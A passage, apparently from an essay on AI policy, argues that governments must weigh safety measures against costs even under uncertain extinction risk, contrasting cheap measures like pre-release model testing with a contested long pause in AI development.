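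The calculation also doesn't determine what to do. A law that cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives on average, but it might also delay medical treatments or let a less careful developer take the lead, and those effects are as hard to estimate as the original risk.

A government has to decide on safety measures even if it refuses to state how likely the danger is. If it turns down a costly measure, it is in effect treating the danger as too small to justify the cost. People whose estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of 100 can still agree to repair old government websites and test models before release, because these measures are cheap and also prevent ordinary harm. They will find it much harder to agree to a long pause in AI development, which makes sense only if the danger is fairly likely and a pause would reduce it.
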